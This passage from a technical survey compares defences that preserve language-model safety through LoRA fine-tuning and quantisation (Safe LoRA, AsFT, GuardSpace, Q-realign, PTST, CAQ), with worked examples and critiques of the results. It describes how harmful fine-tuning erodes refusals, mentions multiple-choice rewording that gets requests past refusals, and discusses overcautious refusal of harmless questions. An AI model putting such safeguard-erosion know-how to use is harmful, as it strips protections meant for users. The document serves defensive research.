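The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Safe LoRA uses a threshold because projecting every layer would also remove much of what the adapter learned about its task.

The correction needs no safety examples or other training data, because V comes entirely from published weights, which already reflect the maker's alignment work. To check whether a base model is a fair substitute for an unsafe one, Hsu and colleagues also built V from a chat model they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. The results were nearly the same.

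### A projection by hand

Suppose a weight matrix has a single column of two numbers, and chat training changed it by V = (0.03, 0.04). The textbook projection is

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Here VᵀV is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025, so C has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The table applies C to three possible adapter changes, with a threshold of 0.35.

| Adapter's change | After projection | Similarity | Result |
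|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.02) | (0.0132, 0.0176) | 0.98 | Keep |
| (0.02, −0.01) | (0.0024, 0.0032) | 0.18 | Replace |
| (−0.03, −0.04) | (−0.03, −0.04) | 1.00 | Keep |

The first two changes are equally large, but the second is almost at right angles to V, so the projection removes most of its length. The third exactly reverses the chat training, yet it passes with a perfect score. A projection keeps everything along a line, in both directions, so the test can't distinguish an adapter that strengthens alignment from one that undoes it.

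This may matter less in practice. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the alignment direction of Llama-2-7B with the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moved the weights, and found the two almost exactly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0006. It also found that Llama-2's weights could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one before safety failed, and Gemma-2's about 67 times as far.

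### What the faster formula does

Inverting a large matrix is slow, so Hsu and colleagues replaced the textbook formula in their main experiments with

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

On an H100 GPU, this took 0.0086 seconds per matrix instead of 2.17, but the new C is no longer a true projection. In the example, ‖V‖ is 0.05, so every entry of the new C is 0.05 times the old one. The second change becomes (0.00012, 0.00016), which points the same way as before but is one-twentieth as long. The similarity stays at 0.18 because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

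The shrinkage is likely to be greater in a real model. For a square matrix with n rows, the new C multiplies a direction by ‖V‖/n on average, which equals the typical size of an entry in V. If chat training moved a typical weight by 0.001, a corrected matrix would keep about a thousandth of the adapter's change in an average direction. "Projecting" a matrix would therefore come close to deleting the adapter's change to it, except along V's few strongest directions, where more of the change would remain and it could even grow.

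One of the paper's experiments fits this reading. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, then corrected every adapted matrix. The corrected model had an attack success rate of 3.03%, the same as the original model's, and an MT-Bench score of 6.34, compared with the original's 6.31. Removing the adapter would have produced nearly the same scores.

The textbook formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, has a different problem. If V is square and has full rank, as the difference between two trained matrices normally will, the formula gives the identity matrix, which leaves the adapter unchanged. Hsu and colleagues nonetheless report that it lowered the average harmfulness score on PureBad from 4.66 for the uncorrected adapter to 1.18. Either their V lacked full rank or rounding in the inversion altered the result.

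### The two sets of weights it needs

Safe LoRA requires the base and chat versions of the exact model being fine-tuned, both at 16 bits. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two versions take 28 GB of disk space. The software can load one matrix at a time, and a 4096 × 4096 matrix takes 34 MB, so GPU memory is not a constraint.

The weights needed to compute V may not be available. Some makers release only a chat version, and others release the weights only in 4 bits. Unpacked 4-bit weights are a poor substitute for the originals, because simple 4-bit rounding typically shifts a weight by about 0.002, as worked out in the previous section. If chat training moved the weights by about 0.001, the difference between two unpacked models would be mostly rounding noise.

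### The original tests

Hsu and colleagues used rank-8 adapters on the query and value attention projections in each layer of Llama-2-7B, 64 matrices in total. Their most realistic test mixed 1,000 examples of dialogue summarisation with the 100 PureBad examples. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. At a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA corrected 7 of the 64 matrices in Llama-2. In Llama-3, about 35% of the matrices needed correction.

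| Model | Original rate | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA | Summary score, LoRA | Summary score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66 | 49.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% | 49.37 | 49.04 |
| Gemma | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% | 49.95 | 46.49 |

On Llama-2, the correction left most of the learned skill in place. Deleting the whole adapter would have returned the summary score to the original model's 34. The correction also helped when the training data contained no harmful examples, lowering the Llama-2 rate from 9.70% to 3.94%. The same harmless data had done almost no damage to Llama-3, so there was little to repair.

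Adding ten safety examples to the training mix, a much simpler defence, did about as well on the Llama models, with rates of 10.30% on Llama-2 and 8.48% on Llama-3. It failed on Gemma, where the rate was 90.61%, and on Alpaca's 50,000 examples, where ten refusals were presumably too few to matter.

Hsu and colleagues also corrected more matrices as the share of harmful data rose: 7 at 10%, 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. A team that doesn't know its data contains harmful examples can't use these figures to decide how many matrices to correct.

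### Safe LoRA on a GPTQ base

Hsu and colleagues worked with unquantised models. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) repeated the summarisation test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, both at full precision and quantised with GPTQ. Le built V from the unquantised models and applied the correction to an adapter trained on the quantised base. The study also covers SPLoRA, a related method that prunes or replaces the parts of an adapter it identifies as unsafe.

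| Base | Method | Attack success rate | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | LoRA | 89.42% | 41.23 |
| Full precision | Safe LoRA | 0.19% | 45.20 |
| Full precision | SPLoRA | 0.38% | 42.74 |
| GPTQ | LoRA | 83.65% | 44.39 |
| GPTQ | Safe LoRA | 0.19% | 44.07 |
| GPTQ | SPLoRA | 0% | 42.88 |

The rates all fit a test of 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, so 0.19% is probably a single harmful answer. The drop is far too large to be due to chance, and the summary score on the GPTQ base barely changed. This is good evidence that a V computed at 16 bits can still correct an adapter on a quantised base.

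The paper is also only two pages long and reports results for one model on one task. Le gives neither the threshold nor the number of corrected matrices, and does not report the unmodified model's rate. The training data included 100 openly harmful examples, so the result doesn't show how the method performs after ordinary benign fine-tuning in 4 bits. Le also asks whether a V built from unpacked 4-bit weights would keep the alignment information, but does not answer this. The rounding sum above suggests that much of it would be lost.

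### Why the results disagree

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest result for Llama 2, using Safe LoRA as a baseline for a method that restores safety during quantisation. Tan, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with 0% to 20% harmful examples. Safe LoRA lowered the rate from 44.23% to 34.03% at 10% harmful data and from 50.96% to 40.96% at 20%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about one point on average. Each figure is the mean of three runs, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the weak result.

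| Test | Model | Training data | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 summaries, 100 harmful | 45.45% | 8.79% | Keyword rule |
| Le | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPTQ | 1,000 summaries, 100 harmful | 83.65% | 0.19% | HarmBench |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca, 10% harmful | 44.23% | 34.03% | Trained classifier |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K, none harmful | 6.93% | 3.18% | Llama Guard |

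The first three tests used the same model, so model family can't explain the gap between them. The threshold is the most likely cause, and Tan and colleagues don't state theirs. In *CSULoRA*, the published value of 0.35 corrected very few matrices and made a negligible difference, so the team switched to 0.5, the default in the released code.

One threshold doesn't suit every model, because the similarity of a random change to the weights depends on the model. If C is a true projection onto k of n directions, that similarity is about √(k/n). With n = 4,096, this equals 0.35 when k is about 500 and 0.5 when k is 1,024. In a model whose chat training changed more than about an eighth of the directions, even a random change would usually pass at 0.35. A team should therefore look at the similarity scores of its own adapter and choose how many matrices to correct, instead of copying a threshold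 from a paper.

Safe LoRA's effect also depends on the model family, even at a fixed threshold. *CSULoRA* trained Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on the same 20,000 examples, 5% of them unsafe, and applied Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5. The rate fell from 48.85% to 4.04% for Gemma-3-4B but rose slightly for Llama-3.2-3B, from 60.58% to 62.12%.

Safe LoRA's effectiveness also depends on the task in the training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on several tasks, each with 10% harmful examples, and scored all the models the same way. Safe LoRA lowered the rate from 48.0% to 11.2% after training on film-review sentiment, but only from 56.0% to 36.0% after training on grade-school mathematics. Training on mathematics may change the weights in ways that are harder to separate from the changes caused by the harmful examples, though nobody has tested this.

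The choice of judge also affects how large the repair appears. Hsu and colleagues used a keyword rule that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. By this rule, the attack success rate for Llama-2 was 86.67% after training on Alpaca, and Safe LoRA cut it to 6.67%. GPT-4 gave the same uncorrected model an average harmfulness score of 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, so at most 31% of the answers can have scored 5 (if a share f scored 5 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 1 + 4f). The keyword rule made both the damage and the repair look larger.

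### Testing at matched task accuracy

Most of these studies fix the training settings in advance, so they may compare adapters that no team would use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead chose checkpoints by how well they did the task. They trained two instruction-tuned Llama models (3.2 with 1 billion parameters and 3.1 with 8 billion) and two Qwen-3 models (4 and 8 billion), each on five harmless datasets. Four have answers that software can check: GSM8K (maths problems), ARC (multiple-choice science questions), Science10k (longer science questions with reasoning) and BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions). The fifth, Alpaca, has no standard accuracy test.

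For every pair of model and dataset, the experiments covered adapters of rank 16 and 64, applied to either the query and value matrices or all the linear layers. There were 80 training runs, all at 16 bits, with a checkpoint saved after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 400 checkpoints. The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that labels a request and its answer as safe or unsafe.

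The tables compare the most accurate LoRA checkpoint with the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint. The first table shows task accuracy in percent, with LoRA listed before Safe LoRA.

| Task | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.8 → 32.7 | 68.5 → 67.8 | 72.8 → 79.1 | 76.8 → 81.6 |
| Science10k | 55.4 → 47.4 | 74.1 → 69.9 | 75.3 → 76.8 | 77.7 → 75.9 |
| ARC | 68.6 → 67.6 | 85.6 → 85.6 | 86.9 → 85.9 | 91.0 → 91.8 |
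| BoolQ | 87.3 → 86.6 | 90.8 → 90.7 | 90.1 → 89.9 | 91.3 → 90.9 |

The second gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

| Task | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.2 → 7.2 | 6.9 → 3.2 | 8.5 → 6.9 | 7.0 → 5.9 |
| Science10k | 10.8 → 8.3 | 3.6 → 6.7 | 14.2 → 8.3 | 5.7 → 9.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 → 4.8 | 6.5 → 5.2 | 48.7 → 5.8 | 35.8 → 18.6 |
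| BoolQ | 17.1 → 17.1 | 7.8 → 10.0 | 5.2 → 5.2 | 7.1 → 8.2 |

Safe LoRA usually reduced accuracy on the Llama models. The loss was under one point in several cases, but on Science10k it was eight points for the small model and four for the larger one. Safety improved in five of the eight results above and did not change in one. In the other two, Llama-8B on Science10k and on BoolQ, the corrected model gave more unsafe answers. These results only partly support Vishnubhotla and colleagues' conclusion that the method improves safety on both Llama models.

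Their more favourable reading depends on a second choice of checkpoint, the Safe LoRA version with the lowest harmfulness. This comparison is uneven because they didn't pick the safest ordinary LoRA checkpoint in the same way. The safest version can also be much less accurate. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, it lowered the unsafe share from 3.2% to 2.5% but cut accuracy from 67.8% to 49.7%.

Safe LoRA improved accuracy and safety for both Qwen models on GSM8K, but made both measures worse for Qwen-8B on Science10k. The gain in accuracy is odd because the method only removes parts of an adapter. The learning rate was fairly high, at 0.0002, so the original adapters may have overshot and shrinking them may have helped. Slight differences in answer format might also have caused errors in the software that extracts the final answer, a problem the study acknowledges.

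Whether a model seems to become safer or less safe can depend on the prompts, as shown earlier for Llama-8B, where SORRY-Bench and a set of openly harmful prompts disagreed. GPT-4o selected the 500 openly harmful prompts, and it agreed with a human check on 78 of 100. The result can also depend on the judge. In the Alpaca runs, a judge that looks for compliance generally gave higher rates than Llama Guard, because some compliant answers are harmless. For Llama-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. A team could therefore find that Safe LoRA worked or failed on the same adapter, depending on which prompts and judge it used.

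### When a one-letter answer counts as unsafe

Safe LoRA's largest apparent success in the study is with Qwen-4B trained on ARC. Llama Guard labelled 48.74% of the LoRA model's answers unsafe, compared with 4.48% for the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint.

ARC's answers are single letters, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the model gave many one-letter replies to harmful prompts too. A reply of "C" to a request for help with a crime gives no help, yet Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe. A Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ had the same problem. When asked for help destroying evidence of a murder, it replied only "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe too.

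The researchers suggest that such replies are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Llama Guard also receives the request along with the answer, so a harmful request may be enough to trigger the unsafe label when the reply is almost empty. The error can be large. If 90% of a model's replies were single letters and Llama Guard labelled half of those unsafe, they would add 45 percentage points to the unsafe rate even though none of them was harmful.

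Safe LoRA weakened the adapter enough for the model to write sentences again. Llama Guard could then classify real answers, and the harmfulness rate fell from 48.74% to 4.48%. Part of that drop therefore reflects recovered writing ability rather than improved safety. The study doesn't relabel the one-letter replies, so the size of the real safety gain is unknown. Choosing the checkpoint for its low harmfulness also exaggerates the drop slightly, since the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint scored 5.75%.

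A keyword rule would make the same mistake, because "C" contains no refusal phrase. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text, and it rises when answers become incoherent. A simpler option for a small team is to count replies shorter than about five words and report them as a separate category.

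A model that answers in single letters can also be unsafe. The study cites work showing that harmful requests can get past refusals when rewritten as multiple-choice questions. A team deploying a multiple-choice model should test it with harmful questions in that format.

### Alternatives before, during and after training

*SaLoRA* (2025) instead adds a fixed safety module before training, designed to preserve the model's internal activations on harmful prompts. The module makes the adapter harder to train, so SaLoRA also initialises the adapter with task-related weights. Independent results are poor. *CSULoRA* reports that SaLoRA lowered the rate for Llama-3.2-3B from 60.58% to 40.58% but raised it for Gemma-3-4B from 48.85% to 54.62%.

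AsFT, the method from Yang and colleagues, uses the same V as Safe LoRA but applies it during training. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

I is the identity matrix, so (I − C)ΔW is the part of the adapter's change outside V's directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The adapter can then learn its task within the permitted directions instead of losing part of what it learned at the end. In a news-classification test with 10% harmful data, the rate for Llama-3-8B was 73.6% with LoRA, 26.4% with Safe LoRA and 15.2% with AsFT, which also had the highest accuracy. If the base weights are unavailable, a variant uses harmful examples to estimate which directions to avoid, but it protects less well. On Llama-2, the average rate over five dataset sizes was 14.8% with LoRA, 9.0% with the variant and 3.2% with the full method.

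Null-space methods look at the model's inputs instead of its alignment history. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, collect the internal values X that a set of harmful prompts produces at each layer. They then build a matrix P that removes every direction those prompts use, so that PX = 0. With the adapter in the form BAP, the layer computes

(W + BAP)X = WX

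The adapter has no effect on those prompts, whatever it learns. When Llama-2 was trained on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, the rate was 3.6% with this method, GuardSpace, and 14.4% with AsFT. Without P it was 52.0%, so P accounts for most of the reduction. The method needs a reasonable sample of harmful prompts: the rate was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

The equation is exact only if X leaves some directions unused. With 520 prompts of 20 tokens each, X would have 10,400 columns, enough to fill a space of 4,096 dimensions. The software therefore probably has to treat rarely used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate.

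*CSULoRA* describes a correction that, like Safe LoRA, runs after training. Safe LoRA either replaces a matrix's change or keeps all of it, whereas CSULoRA shrinks parts of it by different amounts. It splits each change into four blocks, according to whether the block lies within V's main directions on the input side, the output side, both or neither. It keeps the block that lies within both and multiplies each of the others by

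γ = 1 / (1 + E/R)

E is the block's sum of squared entries. R is the same sum for the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total over all four blocks. If the fully aligned block holds 20% of the total and another block holds 40%, then R is 0.25 and that other block's γ is 1 / (1 + 1.6), or 0.38. No threshold is necessary. The attack success rate fell to 1.73% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.35% for Gemma-3-4B, while the instruction-following score fell by 3.8 points for Llama and rose by 1.4 points for Gemma. The developers ran these tests themselves, with a single seed and a refusal-pattern rule as the judge.

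| Method | When it acts | What it constrains | What it needs | Test on a quantised base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | Before and during training | Internal values on harmful prompts | Harmful prompts | None reported |
| GuardSpace | Before and during training | The adapter's effect on harmful prompts | A few hundred harmful prompts | None reported |
| AsFT | During training | Changes outside V's directions | Base and chat weights | None reported |
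| Safe LoRA | After training | Matrices with low similarity | Base and chat weights | Le, on GPTQ |
| SPLoRA | After training | Parts of the adapter it identifies as unsafe | Base and chat weights | Le, on GPTQ |
| CSULoRA | After training | Everything outside V's main directions, by degrees | Base and chat weights | None reported |

Le planned to test SaLoRA on the quantised model as well but gives no figures for it. Both SaLoRA and the full version of GuardSpace alter the frozen base weights before training. On a 4-bit base, that would mean changing the 16-bit weights first and then quantising them again. GuardSpace without its special starting weights avoids this, and it still reached 5.2% on GSM8K. The methods that act after training change only the adapter, so they are the easiest to add to a QLoRA pipeline.

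None of these tests includes the obvious control of shrinking the whole adapter by a constant factor. If much of Safe LoRA's benefit comes from weakening the adapter, halving it might work nearly as well, without needing base weights or a threshold. A team can compare the two methods in an afternoon by ranking the adapted matrices by similarity, correcting the lowest 10%, 30% and 60% in turn, and testing each version against adapters scaled to 75% and 50%. For each version, the team can record task accuracy, the refusal rate and the number of very short replies, running the model in the quantised form that users will get.

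## Q-realign: restoring safety during quantisation

A team that corrects its adapter still has to quantise the merged model, and the new rounding may undo part of the correction. Q-realign, a method from Tan and colleagues, makes the repair during quantisation. It cut the average attack success rate of fine-tuned Llama 2 models from 37.34% to 7.64%, and it can process a 7-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. However, the main results come from 8-bit models. With 4-bit weights, Q-realign did little better than adding a safety instruction to the prompt of an unquantised model.

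### How fine-tuning blurs harmful and harmless prompts

Each layer of a model turns every token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, its activations. Tan and colleagues averaged these lists over the tokens, which gives one point per prompt at each layer. They then measured how far apart the points for harmless and harmful prompts lie:

separation = distance between the two groups' centres / average distance of a prompt from its own group's centre

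If the centres are 6 units apart and a typical prompt lies 2 units from its centre, the separation is 3. If fine-tuning moves the centres to 4 units apart and doubles the typical prompt's distance from its centre to 4, the separation falls to 1 and the groups overlap.

In the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, separation was high in the middle and later layers, and harmful prompts formed a compact cluster. Fine-tuning reduced the separation in most layers and scattered the harmful prompts, more so when the training data included harmful examples. The group also decoded the activations of intermediate layers directly into text, skipping the layers above. In this test, the original model refused nearly all harmful prompts from about layer 20 of 32 onwards. After training on the more heavily contaminated data, it refused fewer than 20% even at layer 30.

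This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that a probe could still tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly after benign fine-tuning. But the two groups of activations can move closer together without overlapping, and purely benign training did little damage in this study, leaving an attack success rate of 3.07%. Blurred activations therefore explain the damage more convincingly in models trained on harmful examples than in models trained only on harmless ones.

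### The probe and the quantiser's settings

Q-realign records where the original model placed harmful prompts, then adjusts the quantisation so that the fine-tuned model places them there again. The record is a linear probe for each layer, which computes

score = w·h + b

Here h is the prompt's averaged activation, and w and b are learned numbers. A positive score means the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. Tan and colleagues took 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 500 harmful ones from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and trained the probes on 80% of them. The probes were more than 90% accurate on the remaining 20% at every layer. Training them takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and a team can reuse them for every model it fine-tunes from the same original.

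Q-realign quantises the model with OmniQuant, an existing post-training method that keeps the model's weights fixed and learns two kinds of settings. One kind controls smoothing, which divides each input channel by a factor s and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. Smoothing can also shift the inputs and compensate for the shift. With inputs of 8 and 0.5 and weights of 0.1 and 0.4, a layer computes 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If s is 4 for the first channel, the inputs become 2 and 0.5, the weights become 0.4 and 0.4, and the result is still 1. The largest input is now 2 instead of 8, so the rounding grid for the inputs can be four times finer.

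Clipping limits the largest weights before rounding. In the block 0.12, −0.70, 0.33, 0.04, a limit of 0.35 would turn −0.70 into −0.35 and make the grid twice as fine for the other weights. At 8 bits, rounding alone would change each weight in the block by far less than 0.35. Smoothing doesn't change a layer's output before rounding, so it can affect behaviour only by changing the rounding errors. Clipping is therefore more likely than smoothing to explain the repair at 8 bits, although Tan and colleagues did not test the two separately.

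### The loss

For each layer, the software chooses the smoothing and clipping settings that minimise

loss = (1 − y) × ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y × λ × log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

The label y is 0 for a harmless prompt and 1 for a harmful one. W and h are the fine-tuned model's weights and activations, Ŵ and ĥ are the quantised versions, and λ sets the strength of the safety term.

For a harmless prompt, only the first term remains. It keeps the quantised layer's output close to the fine-tuned model's, which preserves what the model learned about its task. For a harmful prompt, only the second term remains. It pushes the activation towards the harmful side of the probe's boundary, where the original model put such prompts:

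| Probe score for a harmful prompt | Safety term (λ = 1) | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (looks harmless) | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The push is strongest for the prompts that the fine-tuned model confuses with harmless ones, and it fades once a prompt is well across the boundary. The loss doesn't train the model to write refusals, so Q-realign relies on the fine-tuned model to refuse once the activations are back across the boundary.

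The calibration data consist of 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. The harmful prompts don't need to be paired with answers, so they are easier to collect than the refusal examples that many defences use. The software goes through the data five times for each layer in the first half of the model and 15 times for each in the second half, because Tan and colleagues expected the later layers to matter more for safety.

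### Results at 8 bits

The main comparison used the Llama 2 models from the Safe LoRA test in the previous section, trained on five versions of Alpaca with 0% to 20% harmful examples. For Q-realign, Tan and colleagues quantised the weights and activations to 8 bits. They tested all the models on AdvBench. The comparison included Lisa, which balances task and safety objectives during fine-tuning, and Panacea, which adds perturbations during training so that it can recover safety afterwards.

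| Method | Attack success rate, no harmful data | With 10% harmful data | Average of all five | Average MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.07% | 44.23% | 37.34% | 47.88% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.50% | 34.03% | 30.46% | 46.74% |
| Panacea | 2.10% | 21.35% | 22.38% | 47.48% |
| Lisa | 1.70% | 16.92% | 14.57% | 47.72% |
| PTST | 0.96% | 15.00% | 12.73% | 47.20% |
| Q-realign | 0.77% | 8.65% | 7.64% | 47.19% |

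Four of the five training sets contained harmful examples, so the averages mostly reflect training on contaminated data. The first column of rates is more relevant to a team with clean data. There, Q-realign cut the number of harmful answers from 16 to 4 out of 520, while PTST, the prompt method described below, left 5.

Q-realign also worked on other models and tasks, each with 10% harmful data. The rate fell from 67.11% to 4.02% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.38% to 5.78% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama 2, it fell from 56.54% to 12.69% when the model was trained on film-review sentiment and from 21.53% to 3.46% when it was trained on GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points in these four tests.

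The paper describes all its results as averages of three runs. However, 26 of the 30 attack success rates in the main comparison match a whole number of answers out of 520, and only about a third of three-run averages would. Many of the figures, including those for Safe LoRA, may therefore come from single runs. A different seed could change the gap between Q-realign and PTST on any one dataset, but Q-realign had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and data, so its lead at 8 bits is probably real.

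Q-realign needed 7.0 GB of GPU memory for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.1 GB for the 9-billion-parameter one, because it optimises one layer at a time. LoRA fine-tuning of the smaller model took 28.3 GB in the same set-up, more than a 24 GB card holds. On an A6000, a slower workstation card, Q-realign added 1.4 hours to a 14.5-hour fine-tuning run, compared with 2.2 hours for Lisa and 33.8 for Panacea. A team whose hardware could only run QLoRA would have to merge its adapter into the 16-bit weights before using Q-realign, which Tan and colleagues did not test.

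### PTST and the safety prompt

PTST ("Pure Tuning, Safe Testing") needs no extra GPU time for a repair. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning the model without a safety prompt, then adding one to every request when serving it. A safety prompt is a standing instruction to answer safely, such as the one Meta recommends for Llama 2.

Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with three seeds. They measured safety with DirectHarm4, their own set of 400 direct requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to fail.

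| Prompt in training | Prompt in use | Attack success rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Safety | Safety | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| Plain | Safety | 1.08% | 30.00% |

Using the safety prompt in both stages gave the worst result. A plausible reason is that the model learns to comply in the format it sees during training, so a safety prompt included in every training example loses its effect. A prompt first added at serving time can still trigger the original caution. Lyu and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of the mechanism, but they found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B. With OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, PTST lowered Llama 2's rate from 36.25% to 2.50% with almost no change in accuracy on science questions.

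PTST also helped with requests that resembled the training data. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that start like a maths problem and end by asking for a post that encourages dangerous behaviour. Llama 2 complied with 22% of them after training on GSM8K with the plain prompt, and with 14% when the training data also included 2,483 refusal examples. PTST lowered the rate to 5% without those examples and 4% with them. Refusal examples seem to protect best against requests similar to them.

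The safety prompt reduced accuracy by about three points in the table above, and before fine-tuning it cut Llama 2's GSM8K score from 20.32% to 6.52%. It also works only when the team controls what reaches the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Q-realign changes the model file, so its protection doesn't depend on the prompt. A team that serves its own model could use both, and Lyu and colleagues expected PTST to combine well with other defences, but Tan and colleagues only compared the two against each other and didn't test them together.

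### Q-realign at lower precision

Most small teams quantise to 4 bits, and an appendix reports 4-bit results for Llama 2 trained on Alpaca with 10% harmful data.

| Method | Weights | Activations | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTST | 16 bits | 16 bits | 15.00% | 46.23% |
| Q-realign | 8 bits | 8 bits | 8.65% | 47.77% |
| Q-realign | 4 bits | 16 bits | 13.63% | 45.36% |
| Q-realign | 4 bits | 4 bits | 2.88% | 28.36% |

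The row with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations is the closest to AWQ or a GGUF file. Its attack success rate is 1.4 points below PTST's, or 7 answers out of 520, which is well within sampling error. The model still complied far less often than after plain fine-tuning, so the repair partly worked, but it no longer clearly beat a safety prompt. A fair comparison would also test PTST on a 4-bit model, where rounding might weaken it too.

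The 2.88% in the last row does not indicate a safer model. That model's MMLU score of 28.36% is close to guessing, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that its answers were less coherent and that the low rate is meaningless.

### What the tests leave open

The description of the baselines is unclear. According to the experimental section, every method except Q-realign is in floating point, but the appendix describes plain fine-tuning as the baseline "on which we apply post-training quantization". That could mean the researchers quantised the plain model too, or only that Q-realign starts from it. If the plain model stayed at 16 bits, the main table compares models at different precisions.

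A separate experiment suggests that the safety term contributes to the improvement and that ordinary rounding isn't responsible for it. Tan and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in the calibration data and found that the repair weakened below 75%. The attack success rate was 8.65% at a 75% share and 15.77% at 50%, while accuracy hardly changed. But the result depends heavily on this share, and they appear to have chosen it using the same test they used to report the method's success.

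All the safety tests used AdvBench, which can miss serious damage. Lyu and colleagues found that the same Llama 2 model scored 0.26% on AdvBench and 11.00% on DirectHarm4. The request format may also have made the original damage look larger, because the template that Tan and colleagues print for Alpaca lacks the markers that put Llama 2 in chat mode. With a similar template, Lyu and colleagues measured 10.83% on AdvBench after GSM8K training, compared with 0.26% in chat mode.

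The paper has no measure of needless refusal, which is a serious gap for a method that pushes suspicious prompts further into the refusal region. The probes learned to separate Alpaca instructions from BeaverTails prompts, which differ in topic and style as well as in harmfulness. A harmless question about killing a stuck computer process could therefore fall on the harmful side of the boundary. MMLU, sentiment labels and maths problems would hardly reveal this, because they contain few requests that an overcautious model would refuse.

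A team can check for overcaution by quantising the same fine-tuned model twice at the bit width it plans to serve, once with λ set to zero and once with the safety term. It then gives both versions harmful requests from a source other than AdvBench, along with about 100 harmless questions that mention weapons, drugs or hacking. If the version with the safety term refuses many more of the harmless questions, part of its apparent safety is overcaution.

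### A contrastive loss for 4-bit models

*Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the setting in which Q-realign broke down. A later version of the paper, *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, calls the method Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ). Unlike Q-realign, CAQ tries to keep a chat model safe during quantisation when its safety training is still intact, and does not repair a model that fine-tuning has damaged.

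Like Q-realign, CAQ leaves the weights fixed and learns how to transform them before rounding. Its loss compares the next-token probabilities of three models:

loss = KL(chat ‖ quantised) − α × KL(base ‖ quantised)

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term pulls the quantised model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained base. Wee and colleagues compute the first term over the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the second over the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. They set α to 0.75.

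Suppose only three tokens can start the answer to a harmful request: "I" (as in "I can't"), "Sure" and "The". The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the base model gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The table shows the loss for three possible quantised models.

| Quantised model's probabilities | KL from chat | KL from base | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 (partly back to base) | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
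| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 (same as chat) | 0 | 1.39 | −1.04 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 (more cautious than chat) | 0.08 | 2.66 | −1.91 |

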